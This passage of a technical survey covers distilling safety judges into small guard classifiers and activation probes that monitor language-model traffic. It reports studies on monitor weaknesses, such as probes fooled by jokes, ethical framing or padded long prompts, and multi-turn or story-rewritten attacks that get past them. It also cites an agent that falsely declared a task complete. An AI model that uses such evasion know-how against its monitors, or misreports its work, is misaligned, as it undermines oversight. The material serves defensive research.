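Soft labels can preserve that difference if the judge's probabilities are informative. A developer can compute one by comparing the probabilities the judge gives to "unsafe" and "safe" as its next token. But *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning tends to push these probabilities towards 0 or 1. In one example, the judge gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% afterwards. Soft labels this close to 0 or 1 contain little more information than hard labels, and they make the judge's mistakes look certain.

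The same problem makes a judge less useful as a monitor. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for safety classification and set its threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of harmless text. Its average recall was 40.0% when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first, even though reasoning improved accuracy overall. Asking models to state their confidence in words was worse, with zero recall at this threshold on several datasets. Combining the scores from direct answers and from reasoning preserved the advantages of both, so the combined score may also make a better soft label. Another option is to run the judge several times and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the label, so two out of three would give 0.67.

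Written rationales contain the most information, but learning to write them can make a student worse at giving a verdict without them. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had the large model GLM-5.1 label publicly available safety data with a rationale, the user's intent, a risk category and a verdict. They trained a 4-billion-parameter student that outputs the intent, category and verdict but no rationale. The table shows the student's average F1 on 17 test sets. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

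| Training targets | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Category and verdict | 0.851 |
| With intent added | 0.856 |
| Intent, and a rationale for every example | 0.828 |
| Intent, and rationales for half the examples | 0.840 |
| Intent, and rationales for all borderline cases and half the rest | 0.860 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the harm from full rationales to the mismatch between training, where the student writes out its reasoning, and use, where it doesn't. The training objective may also contribute, because it sums the loss over every token. If a rationale has 150 tokens and the labels have ten, the labels account for about 6% of the terms in that sum.

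The intent label works a little like the components in knowledge transfer, because the student has to predict part of the judge's analysis before giving a verdict. It adds only a few tokens, but it raised F1 by only half a point.

The last row's advantage over intent labels alone is just as small, and large changes in both directions partly cancel in the average. The score fell from 0.798 to 0.702 on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, and rose from 0.874 to 0.936 on the XSTest prompts, which include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This pattern would fit a student that had become less likely to flag any prompt.

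Further training on hard cases helped more. Liu and colleagues ran the student three times on each training example. If it was wrong every time, they trained it on the example again with a rationale, which raised the average F1 from 0.860 to 0.864. If it was only sometimes wrong, they trained it to prefer its correct answers to its incorrect ones, which brought the average to 0.878.

A student can also reason without writing words. *RealGuard* (2026) replaces the written rationale with a short series of internal vectors. Its models take 27 to 57 milliseconds per decision, 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning. On 3,095 adversarial examples, the 3-billion-parameter versions of the two were about equally accurate, with F1 scores of 94.05 and 93.97 out of 100.

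### When to keep the judge

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 for developers who want to skip distillation. It comes in two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Each model takes a policy and content to check against it, then returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI recommends the models when a harm is new or changing, the subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, labelled examples are scarce, or speed matters less than good, explainable labels.

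OpenAI also recommends considering a trained classifier for "more complex risks", which seems to conflict with its advice about nuanced subjects. The two recommendations are consistent if the choice depends on the number of good labels. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can learn distinctions that a reasoner has trouble deriving from the policy, but one trained on a few hundred probably can't.

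A policy-reading judge makes many mistakes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that gives a model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if every verdict is right. The 120b model scored 46.3%, the 20b model 43.6% and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these scores. For example, if there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that scored 46.3% would be right about each policy 86% of the time. An error rate of 14% would still put many wrong labels into a training set.

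Small guard models get similar scores. In the tests that Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, DT-Guard averaged an F1 of 0.878, against 0.858 for Qwen3Guard-8B and 0.845 for YuFeng-XGuard-8B, both twice its size. *RealGuard*, from August 2026, reports an average F1 of 84.91 out of 100 for its 8-billion-parameter model across requests, refusals and replies, though some Qwen3Guard models scored higher on requests. The two papers use different tests and calculate F1 differently, so their averages are not comparable.

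On ToxicChat, a set of real queries to a chatbot, DT-Guard scored 0.697 and Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.617. OpenAI reports 0.799 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which was given a short policy written for the test. The testing conditions may have differed, but the gap suggests how far a guard's score can fall when its training labels define harm differently from the test.

Some small guards now also read a policy. *RePolicy* (2026), a study of how agent safeguards select and apply policies, compares models including DynaGuard-4B, which enforces user-written policies, and Granite Guardian 4.1-8B, which judges content against stated criteria. The policy isn't privileged information for such models, because they still have it when deployed. Developers can also share policies that a judge can use directly. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced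 teen safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Teachers with extra information in the prompt

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train agents in which one language model is both teacher and student, and only the teacher's prompt contains the privileged information. This information comes from a stronger model's successful attempts at a task. It can be the full list of tool calls, the tool names alone, or a hint that the model being trained writes after reading the attempt.

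Their main method, *π-Distill*, trains both roles together by maximizing

α · J(teacher) + (1 − α) · J(student).

J(teacher) is the teacher's average reward minus β · KL(teacher‖student), where KL measures how far the teacher's output probabilities are from the student's. This penalty discourages the teacher from solutions that the student would be very unlikely to produce. J(student) rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's successful attempts and has the same penalty. On travel planning and simulated customer service, π-Distill outperformed the usual combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even when that combination could also use the stronger model's reasoning.

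In a second method, *on-policy self-distillation*, the student makes the attempts and training pulls its output towards what the teacher would have written at each point. Penaloza and colleagues found this worked well in some cases. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* that a version of it can leave an agent worse than before training. In one of their examples, the teacher's prompt included the location of the data for a task, and the teacher finished in two confident steps. The student copied this two-step approach without knowing where the data was. It queried the wrong source, then declared the task complete and submitted an answer without calculating anything.

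The two papers don't directly contradict each other because they use different tasks and objectives. Su and colleagues argue that the information should help the model produce successful attempts, but that the student shouldn't have to match a teacher that has it. Their method adds an instruction to the prompt only for tasks the model usually fails, then trains on the resulting attempts with an ordinary reward. Average scores were 7% to 58% higher, in relative terms, than with reinforcement learning alone.

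A classifier that gives a single verdict can't compound its errors over many steps as an agent can. But if it learns to write rationales from the examples of a judge that had access to server logs, it may learn to claim that the logs show a deletion when it has no access to them.

The direction of the KL penalty also matters when the student outputs only a verdict. In the example of the ten identical transcripts, a teacher with the logs might give the three harmful ones a 0.99 probability of being harmful and the other seven 0.01. A student that minimizes KL(teacher‖student) learns the average, 0.30, which is well calibrated. A student that minimizes KL(student‖teacher), the form used in Penaloza and colleagues' on-policy method, averages the log-odds and learns 0.14, less than half the true rate. Their method also uses a reward, which would change this result.

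Privileged information can do more harm than good if it contains a wrong interpretation. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (Deng, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images, where an innocent-looking picture and question may be dangerous together. The researchers gave notes on the user's intent to a teacher model and tested it on 300 inputs before any distillation. The table shows the percentage of replies that were both fully safe and helpful, and the percentage that began with a refusal.

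| Notes in the teacher's prompt | Safe and helpful | Refused at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 12.9 |
| Notes from an existing dataset | 11.7 | 45.0 |
| Notes limited to the evidence | 41.7 | 12.1 |
| The same notes, shuffled among inputs | 23.3 | 17.1 |

Some of the existing notes invented motives that neither the image nor the text supported, and others assumed the worst about an ambiguous request. The teacher's average safety score still rose slightly with these notes, from 1.63 to 1.77, so a test of safety alone would have rated them an improvement. For the new notes, one model recorded what was visible in the image and another recorded what was literally in the text. A third model combined the two records, and an auditing model checked the result for unsupported claims. The new notes preserved uncertainty and left out safety labels and instructions to refuse.

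Deng and colleagues then trained a student with 1,447 of the new notes. On two combined test sets, the share of safe and helpful replies rose from 43.9% to 53.5%. Shuffling the notes lowered that share in all five groups of tests, so the gain depended on each note matching its input. Their student answers users, but training a monitor would carry a similar risk. If the judge's notes routinely describe ambiguous requests as ill-intentioned, the monitor will learn to flag harmless ones.

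### Errors in the judge's labels

Taking the majority of several verdicts can correct a judge's random mistakes. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three verdicts is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Repetition doesn't help when the judge misapplies the policy in the same way each time. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. A developer who trains on rationales should therefore check them against the policy.

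Liu and colleagues combined repeated judge runs with human review. They started with 1.9 million examples from existing datasets and kept those on which GLM-5.1 agreed with the original label. For the rest, they ran the judge three more times. If all three runs supported a new label, experts either confirmed it or discarded the example. If the runs disagreed, they labeled the example "borderline", which records the uncertainty but not which label most runs supported.

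This procedure kept 58% of the examples. It cannot detect mistakes that the judge shares with the original dataset, and it may remove many of the difficult cases that are most useful for training the student. The comparison also covered only the safety verdict, so a wrong account of the user's intent could remain in the training data if the verdict was right.

It is sometimes better to discard a whole source of data. Sharma and colleagues trained the prototype partly on attacks that a language model had generated. They left this data out of the improved chemical-weapons classifiers because its supposedly benign examples were too similar to the harmful categories and made the labels noisier.

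Relabelling is most important when the examples come from real traffic, where harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sampled exchanges are harmful, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It labels 1,089 exchanges harmful, of which 999 are harmless, so 92% of the harmful labels are wrong. Experts can correct these by reviewing only the exchanges labelled harmful, about 1% of the sample. The ten harmful exchanges that the judge missed are much harder to find, because they are mixed in with 98,901 harmless ones. One way to look for them without reviewing every exchange is to train a first student on the corrected labels, then have experts check the examples labelled harmless that it scores highest.

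## How can a model's own activations stand in for a judge?

An activation probe reuses numbers that the monitored model has already computed, whereas even a small text classifier has to process the exchange again. For every token, each of the model's layers produces a list of these numbers, called an activation, and a probe usually takes its input from just one layer. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers per token.

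The simplest probe gives token t the score

sₜ = θ·aₜ + b,

where aₜ is the token's activation, θ is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The logistic function σ turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50%. Training adjusts only θ and b and leaves the monitored model unchanged.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. The estimate leaves out the computation that produces the activations, so it applies only to a company that runs the monitored model and can read its internals. A new version of that model would normally need a new probe, because θ is fitted to the old model's activations.

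### Combining the scores of many tokens

Labels usually apply to a whole exchange, so a probe has to turn many token scores into one. For a text of T tokens, the main options are:

- the mean, (1/T) Σ sₜ
- the maximum, max sₜ
- a softmax-weighted average, Σ wₜsₜ, where wₜ is proportional to e^(sₜ/φ) and the weights add up to 1
- an attention-weighted average, Σ wₜ(v·aₜ), where wₜ is proportional to e^(q·aₜ)
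- the maximum of rolling means, which averages the scores in every window of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average

The softmax version approaches the maximum when the temperature φ is very small and the mean when φ is very large. An attention probe learns one list of weights, v, to score how dangerous each token looks and another, q, to determine how much that token counts.

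Suppose a user pastes in a long document containing a dangerous 20-token passage. The probe scores each of those tokens at 6 and every other token at −2, and it flags the document if the combined score is above 0. The last column of the table shows a harmless document in which one stray word scores 6.

| Rule | Passage in 1,000 tokens | Passage in 1,000,000 tokens | Stray word in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
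| Mean | −1.84 | −2.00 | −1.99 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Softmax, φ = 1 | 5.87 | −1.55 | 3.99 |
| Maximum of rolling means, ten tokens | 6 | 6 | −1.2 |

The mean misses the passage even in a document of 1,000 tokens, giving the document a 14% probability of being dangerous although each of the passage's 20 tokens alone gets 99.8%. Softmax weighting finds the passage in 1,000 tokens but not in a million, because the tiny weights of the harmless tokens add up. The maximum finds it at any length, but a single misleading word can cause a false alarm. Here, rolling means find the passage without raising that false alarm, though they would miss a danger that showed in only one or two tokens.

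### Who supplied the labels

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested such probes on different targets. McKenzie and colleagues looked for *high-stakes* interactions, in which the model's output or actions could have serious real-world consequences. A patient's question about a dangerous symptom is high-stakes even though the patient is doing nothing wrong. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic looked for requests for information about biological weapons (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for requests for help with cyberattacks. Li and Xue (2026) monitored replies for many kinds of unsafe content (*Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*).

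The source of the labels determines what each study can show.

| Study | Training labels | Test labels |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | GPT-4o's scores for text that GPT-4o had written | GPT-4o's scores for existing datasets |
| Cunningham and colleagues | The categories from which Claude 3.5 models wrote the prompts | The origin of each prompt, plus a classifier's verdicts on replies to human attackers |
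| Kramár and colleagues | Cybersecurity experts for short security prompts, the origin of the prompt for most others | The same |
| Li and Xue | Verdicts of the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | The same guard, and people for 1,000 examples |

Li and Xue's probe is the clearest case of distilling a judge, because the guard model gave verdicts on exchanges it had not written. Anthropic trained its probes on synthetic labels, and Google trained its probes partly on labels from human experts. McKenzie and colleagues combined synthetic data with a judge. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 examples on request, then scored the stakes of each from 1 to 10, giving a reason and a confidence level. The researchers dropped the examples with middling scores or low confidence and reduced the rest to two classes, so the probe was not trained on GPT-4o's reasons or the finer distinctions in its scores. The other three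 studies also used yes-or-no labels.

Because GPT-4o also labelled the test data, McKenzie and colleagues' results measure agreement with GPT-4o. As a check, the paper's main contributors labelled 20 examples from each test set. They agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6% of the time. Both figures would probably be lower on real traffic, because the test sets leave out cases GPT-4o found ambiguous.

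### Probes compared with language-model monitors

McKenzie and colleagues read the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the probes on six datasets unlike the training examples, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health and conversations in which a model uses tools. Half the cases in each dataset were high-stakes. The attention probe's AUROC averaged 0.916, compared with over 0.99 on new synthetic examples. The softmax and mean probes did about as well, but a probe that read only the last token did consistently worse.

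The language models in the comparison had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Some received a prompt asking about the stakes, while others were fine-tuned on the probe's training data. The probe outperformed all the 1-billion-parameter monitors and a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma, although better training settings might have helped Gemma. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama and the prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters outperformed the probe. The margin is unclear because the paper reports an average AUROC for the prompted 70-billion-parameter model of 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another.

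That model was Llama-3.3-70B, the same model whose activations the probe reads. The probe therefore recovers only part of what the model can work out when asked directly. The probe also did worse at a strict threshold. With 1% of low-stakes cases flagged, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

The probe's errors suggest that it relied partly on vocabulary. In one test, a user had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit doors and asked whether this was wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes until the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Other wording made it underestimate the stakes:

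- Jokes sometimes lowered the score of a high-stakes prompt.
- Ethical language misled it, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering".
- A request for a Barcelona itinerary lowered the score of the request that followed it, for instructions on harassing people in the street.
- In a prompt about a jammer, the probe scored "jammer" as high-stakes but paid most attention to "research" and "purposes", and so judged the prompt low-stakes.

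These examples come from a set of about 100 prompts that the researchers wrote to fool the probe, so they don't show how common such errors are. The training data probably contributed to the errors. A classifier that only counted words correctly classified 88.9% of the training examples, using words such as "crisis" and "minor". But a similar word-based classifier did far worse than the probe on the six test sets, so the probe had learned more than a list of words.

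A few examples from the setting where the probe will be used can improve it. Four of the datasets had spare examples, and further training on 32 of them, half high-stakes, raised the probe's average AUROC. With enough examples, it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The synthetic data still helped even with 256 new examples. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the language-model monitors the same extra training, which might have improved them too. Finding the examples can also take a lot of work when the harm is rare.

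Combining a probe with a language model often worked better than either alone. McKenzie and colleagues sent the language model the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. Adding even a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Gemma, which did worse than the probe on its own, improved the result. Adding the probe to a prompted 70-billion-parameter model didn't improve accuracy, but the combination performed nearly as well as the large model alone and used much less compute. Choosing cases near the median makes sense when half of all cases are high-stakes. Few cases in real traffic are high-stakes, so the median case would usually be plainly harmless, and they don't recommend this rule for deployment.

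### Retraining the last layer

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also tested classifiers that branch off near the end of the monitored model. A retrained copy of the last layer takes the activations from the layer below and produces a verdict, while the original layer still helps generate the reply.

They compared this classifier with three linear probes, all of which read only the prompt. One averaged the activations of all tokens. Another kept an exponential moving average of the token probabilities pₜ,

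EMAₜ = 0.5pₜ + 0.5EMAₜ₋₁,

and used its highest value as the final score. The third, a *suffix probe*, added a question to the end of the prompt asking whether the dialogue contained harmful biological information. It then read the activation at the last token, where the model would be about to answer.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues trained separate classifiers of several sizes on the same roughly 70,000 prompts. They ranked all the methods by recall at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The compute figures in the table are illustrative shares of what the monitored model uses, since Anthropic doesn't publish the model's design.

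| Monitor | Cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate classifier costing 25% |

The mean and moving-average probes used the same training procedure, so the large gap between them comes from how they combine token scores at inference. Retraining up to 16 layers did not clearly improve on retraining one.

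The retrained layer's advantage appeared only on unfamiliar prompts. On prompts like those in its training data, it had a similar loss to much smaller classifiers, which did far worse on the real test. A developer who chose a monitor by its loss on held-out synthetic data could therefore reject the better one. Cunningham and colleagues think the large model underneath helps the retrained layer generalize.

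The test included 2,500 prompts from people attacking Anthropic's models, but they were trying to get past different classifiers. A probe might do worse against someone trying to defeat it. Cunningham and colleagues also say that distillation or more training data might make small separate classifiers competitive again. In the later *Constitutional Classifiers++*, they report combining both approaches by running linear probes alongside a separate classifier.

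### When the input becomes much longer

Google's work on probes for Gemini shows how badly a probe can fail when its inputs change. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, which were short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations. They then tested them on prompts padded with computer code. The harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, and the attacks had a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

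Kramár and colleagues tried several new designs, all of which first pass each activation through a small neural network. *MultiMax* then adds up the highest token score from each of several scoring heads. *Rolling attention* calculates an attention-weighted average over every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, to generate and test about 2,500 probe designs.

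The table gives error rates as percentages. The moving-average probe follows Anthropic's design, and the last row is a language model with a prompt.

| | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
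| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Rolling attention | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.7 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 32.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

The results for long prompts resemble those for the 20-token passage. The mean and attention probes missed nearly all the long attacks because harmless tokens outweighed the dangerous ones. The moving-average and MultiMax probes, which respond to brief peaks, caught almost all of them but flagged many more harmless prompts. Rolling attention missed few attacks and flagged few harmless prompts, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for further study.

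Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the computing resources. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerator chips' memory, so the computer has to keep moving them in and out. A better rule for combining scores gave similar results without the extra resources.

AlphaEvolve's two selected designs both use maxima much as MultiMax does, which is some evidence that the approach is good. The final AlphaEvolve probe and rolling attention were statistically indistinguishable overall, so the best design is harder to identify. On ordinary classification tasks, where the test examples resembled the training examples, a standard attention probe did as well as either. The new designs matter mainly when a monitor must handle inputs much longer than those it was trained on.

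Rolling attention, which changes how the probe combines scores, still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. This may be partly because only 41 of the training examples were multi-turn attacks. The figures for harmless multi-turn conversations are all consistent with a sample of just 61, so small differences between them are unreliable. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, rolling attention missed 42.5% of them and Flash missed 20.7%. Google has nevertheless deployed probes informed by this work in user-facing versions of Gemini.

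### Stopping a reply while the model writes it

The Google and Anthropic studies monitored only prompts. Li and Xue built probes that score an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's replies token by token and can stop them midway. Their main probe is a small two-layer network that takes the model's layer 21 activations as input.

On 2,444 exchanges, mostly assessing compliance with Chinese content rules, the probe reproduced the guard model's verdicts with an F1 of 0.941. A linear probe scored 0.892. Li and Xue then had a language-model agent search for a better design overnight. It ran 177 trials and kept 11 changes. The most useful were training on only the 16 highest-scoring tokens in each exchange and adding a linear score to the network's score. After training on about 600,000 exchanges, the new design reached an F1 of 0.975 on the validation data. This figure may be slightly optimistic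 because it comes from the best of several layers, chosen on the same data.

The original probe agreed closely with the guard, but less closely with human judgements. Li and Xue tested it on 1,000 English-language examples, half of them unsafe, from BeaverTails, a dataset with human safety labels.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, default threshold | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Probe, threshold tuned for this task | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.795 |
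| Guard models | | | about 0.85 |

At its default threshold, the probe missed almost two-thirds of the unsafe replies, and its F1 was lower than the 0.67 a monitor would get by flagging everything. Tuning the threshold recovered most of the loss, so the probe's scores still ordered the replies fairly well, but it was still a weaker classifier than the two guards, including its teacher. The test doesn't separate what the probe failed to learn from the effect of moving from mainly Chinese training data to English.

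The probe's advantage is its efficiency. It adds 8 MB of weights and about 0.1 milliseconds of delay per reply, while a guard that waits for the complete reply adds about half a second. A guard that reads replies as they appear adds 40 to 54 milliseconds and occupies an additional graphics processor. The probe uses thousands of times less compute than either guard. This reduction is smaller than the million-fold one McKenzie and colleagues estimated, partly because the probe's network has about four million weights instead of a few thousand.

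On Li and Xue's own Chinese test set, the probe interrupted about 92% of unsafe replies within the first fifth of their length. Its F1 against the guard's verdicts was 0.899 on that set, 0.750 on BeaverTails and 0.792 on a set of adversarial Chinese prompts. These are the best results for each test set from a search over about 20,000 combinations of settings, so a monitor would probably do worse in a new deployment.

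Li and Xue also tried checking fewer tokens. Checking every second token changed F1 by less than one point. Checking only every hundredth token cut recall to between 19% and 27%, because many unsafe passages are shorter than the gap between checks. The probe's labels matched its teacher's less closely when users disguised words with similar-sounding or similar-looking characters. Its F1 was between 0.80 and 0.88 in those categories, compared with nearly 1 in categories such as self-harm.

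## Which distinctions does the student lose, and why?

A student can agree closely with its teacher on average but much less on particular kinds of case. Li and Xue's probe, for example, matched its teacher almost perfectly on self-harm but less closely on disguised words. A student can lose a distinction because its features don't show it, the training loss gives it too little weight, the student is too small to represent it, or the training set has too few examples of it. These causes need different remedies, so a developer who wants to restore a distinction has to find out which cause is responsible.

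### Cases that look identical to the student

Suppose several exchanges have the same ordinary features x, but the teacher gives them different scores s. The student must give them all a single score, f. Write m for the teacher's average score among them. Under squared error, the student's average loss is

(f − m)² + the variance of s around m.

The student's score affects only the first term, so the best choice is f = m. Under cross-entropy, the average loss is

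−m log f − (1 − m) log(1 − f).

Its slope is (f − m) / (f(1 − f)), which is zero only at f = m. So with either loss, the best student returns the teacher's average score given x. More data, a larger model or longer training can bring a student closer to that average but can't improve on it.

The average can bury a serious case. Suppose 1,000 exchanges look identical to the student, while the teacher, which can read the server logs, gives ten of them 0.99 and the other 990 a score of 0.01. The best student gives every one of them

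(10 × 0.99 + 990 × 0.01) / 1,000 = 0.0198.

The student now ranks an ordinary borderline case, which the teacher might score at 0.4, far above ten exchanges that the teacher is almost certain are harmful. This ranking is still sensible given the information the student has, because a reviewer would have to read about 100 of the identical exchanges to find a harmful one.

Bokov and colleagues, whose deployment map can use the same kind of average, assume that the distribution of x* for a given x is a fixed property of the data. Attackers can break this assumption. If they notice that such exchanges get through, and the harmful ones rise from ten to 100 in every 1,000, the correct score becomes 0.108, but the student will keep returning 0.0198 until someone retrains it.

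In practice, x often contains traces of x*, and the student can keep any distinctions it can recover from them. In *Single-Exam Mammography Risk Prediction with Privileged History Distillation*, Karimian, Belharbi and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a woman would develop breast cancer within one to five years. Their student receives only the current mammogram. In training, it learns to predict embeddings of up to four earlier examinations and to imitate teachers that receive the real ones. The table gives AUROC for one of their two model designs on two datasets.

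| | Current examination only | Student with predicted history | Model with real history |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAW-CC, 1 year | 0.922 | 0.913 | 0.914 |
| CSAW-CC, 5 years | 0.829 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| OMI-DB, 1 year | 0.845 | 0.893 | 0.900 |
| OMI-DB, 5 years | 0.759 | 0.793 | 0.797 |

Where real history improved the predictions, the student recovered nearly all of the improvement from a single examination. The useful information must therefore have been in the current image already, and the history helped the student find it. For one-year risk on CSAW-CC, real history brought no improvement, so the student had none to recover. The gains were also clear at low false-positive rates, which matter most for a monitor. But history may not explain all of the gains. On CSAW-CC, the student slightly outperformed the model with real history at five years, perhaps partly because it had a separate teacher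 for each time span.

### Cases that hardly affect the loss

A student can also miss a distinction that its features show clearly. Suppose 100 of a million training exchanges are severe, and the teacher scores each of them at 0.95. If the student scores them at 0.1, the extra cross-entropy for each one is

0.95 log(0.95 / 0.1) + 0.05 log(0.05 / 0.9) = 1.99 nats,

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones. Averaged over the million exchanges, that comes to 0.0002 nats. Scoring the other 999,900 exchanges at 0.012 instead of the teacher's 0.01 costs almost as much, 0.00018 nats. Anyone who judged the student by its average loss could hardly tell a failure on every severe case from a trivial bias on harmless ones.

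A flexible enough student, trained for long enough, would get both groups right despite the low weight, because that still minimizes the loss. The weight matters when the student has to make some errors, either because the student is small, because training penalizes complexity or because training stops early. The errors then occur where they add least to the loss.

Distinctions between kinds of harm have the same problem. Kim (2025), in *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher*, sorts classes into groups and splits the usual distillation loss into two parts:

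KL(teacher‖student) = KL between groups + Σ p_G × KL within group G,

where p_G is the total probability that the teacher gives to group G. Kim's groups are frequent, medium and rare classes of photographs, but the formula holds for any grouping. Take a monitor with three outputs: harmless, minor harm and severe harm. For one exchange, the teacher's probabilities are 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, and the student swaps the last two. Within the harmful group, the student has the odds backwards, an error of 0.83 nats. Since the teacher gives the group a probability of only 0.10, the loss rises by 0.083. Over all traffic, the average weight on telling minor from severe harm is the teacher's average probability of harm, which is tiny when harm is rare.

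### Small students and rare examples

The clearest evidence on the effect of size comes from networks that researchers compressed directly instead of distilling. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compressed image classifiers either by pruning, which removed up to 90% of the weights, or by storing the weights with less precision. They trained 30 networks for each level of pruning and checked which classes' accuracy changed significantly more or less than average.

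On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing half the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 classes changed by an amount significantly different from the average. With 90% of the weights removed, overall accuracy was 72.6% and 637 classes differed significantly from the average change. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. A test at the 5% level would pick out about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance, so the 58 classes affected by the mildest loss of precision are little evidence of a real effect, while the counts for removing weights are far above what chance would produce.

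Hooker and colleagues then looked at the images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed. Unpruned networks classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. Participants in an 85-person study judged that 44% of these images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the other images. But they also found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images, compared with 9% of the others, so some of what the pruned networks lost was not worth keeping.

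A monitor must make a fine distinction to tell an authorized security test from an unauthorized one. Whether a small student can do this depends on how hard the whole task is for a model of its size. Pruning significantly affected one or two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, and Hooker and colleagues suspect that even the pruned network had enough weights left for such a simple task.

Scarcity of examples is a separate problem that a larger student doesn't solve. If one kind of severe harm occurs once in 100,000 exchanges, a random training set of 100,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example of it and a 37% chance of containing exactly one. A student can't tell from one example whether the instructions, the topic or some accident of phrasing made the exchange severe.

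### How distillation divides its gains among classes

Unlike pruning, distillation usually improves a small model's average accuracy. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) tested whether every class improves. They compared distilled students with students trained on the labels alone, using standard sets of photographs and versions in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Kim made similar comparisons on other skewed datasets. The table shows the change from distillation in percentage points. "Worst ten" means the ten classes on which each model did worst.

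| | All classes | Hardest or rarest classes |
|---|---|---|
| Lukasik and colleagues, ImageNet | +0.4 | −2.6 (worst ten) |
| Lukasik and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | +1.9 | +2.5 (worst ten) |
| Lukasik and colleagues, skewed CIFAR-100 | +2.2 | −1.5 (worst ten) |
| Lukasik and colleagues, skewed CIFAR-10 | +1.9 | +4.4 (worst class) |
| Kim, skewed TinyImageNet, similar student | +0.8 | −1.4 (rarest third) |
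| Kim, skewed TinyImageNet, different student design | +8.0 | +0.9 (rarest third) |
| Kim, moderately skewed ImageNet | +1.9 | +1.7 (rarest third) |

Average accuracy rose in all seven rows, but the hardest or rarest classes lost accuracy in three of them. Rarity alone doesn't predict the loss. In skewed CIFAR-10, the hardest class gained more than the average, perhaps because a student can learn ten simple classes from few examples.

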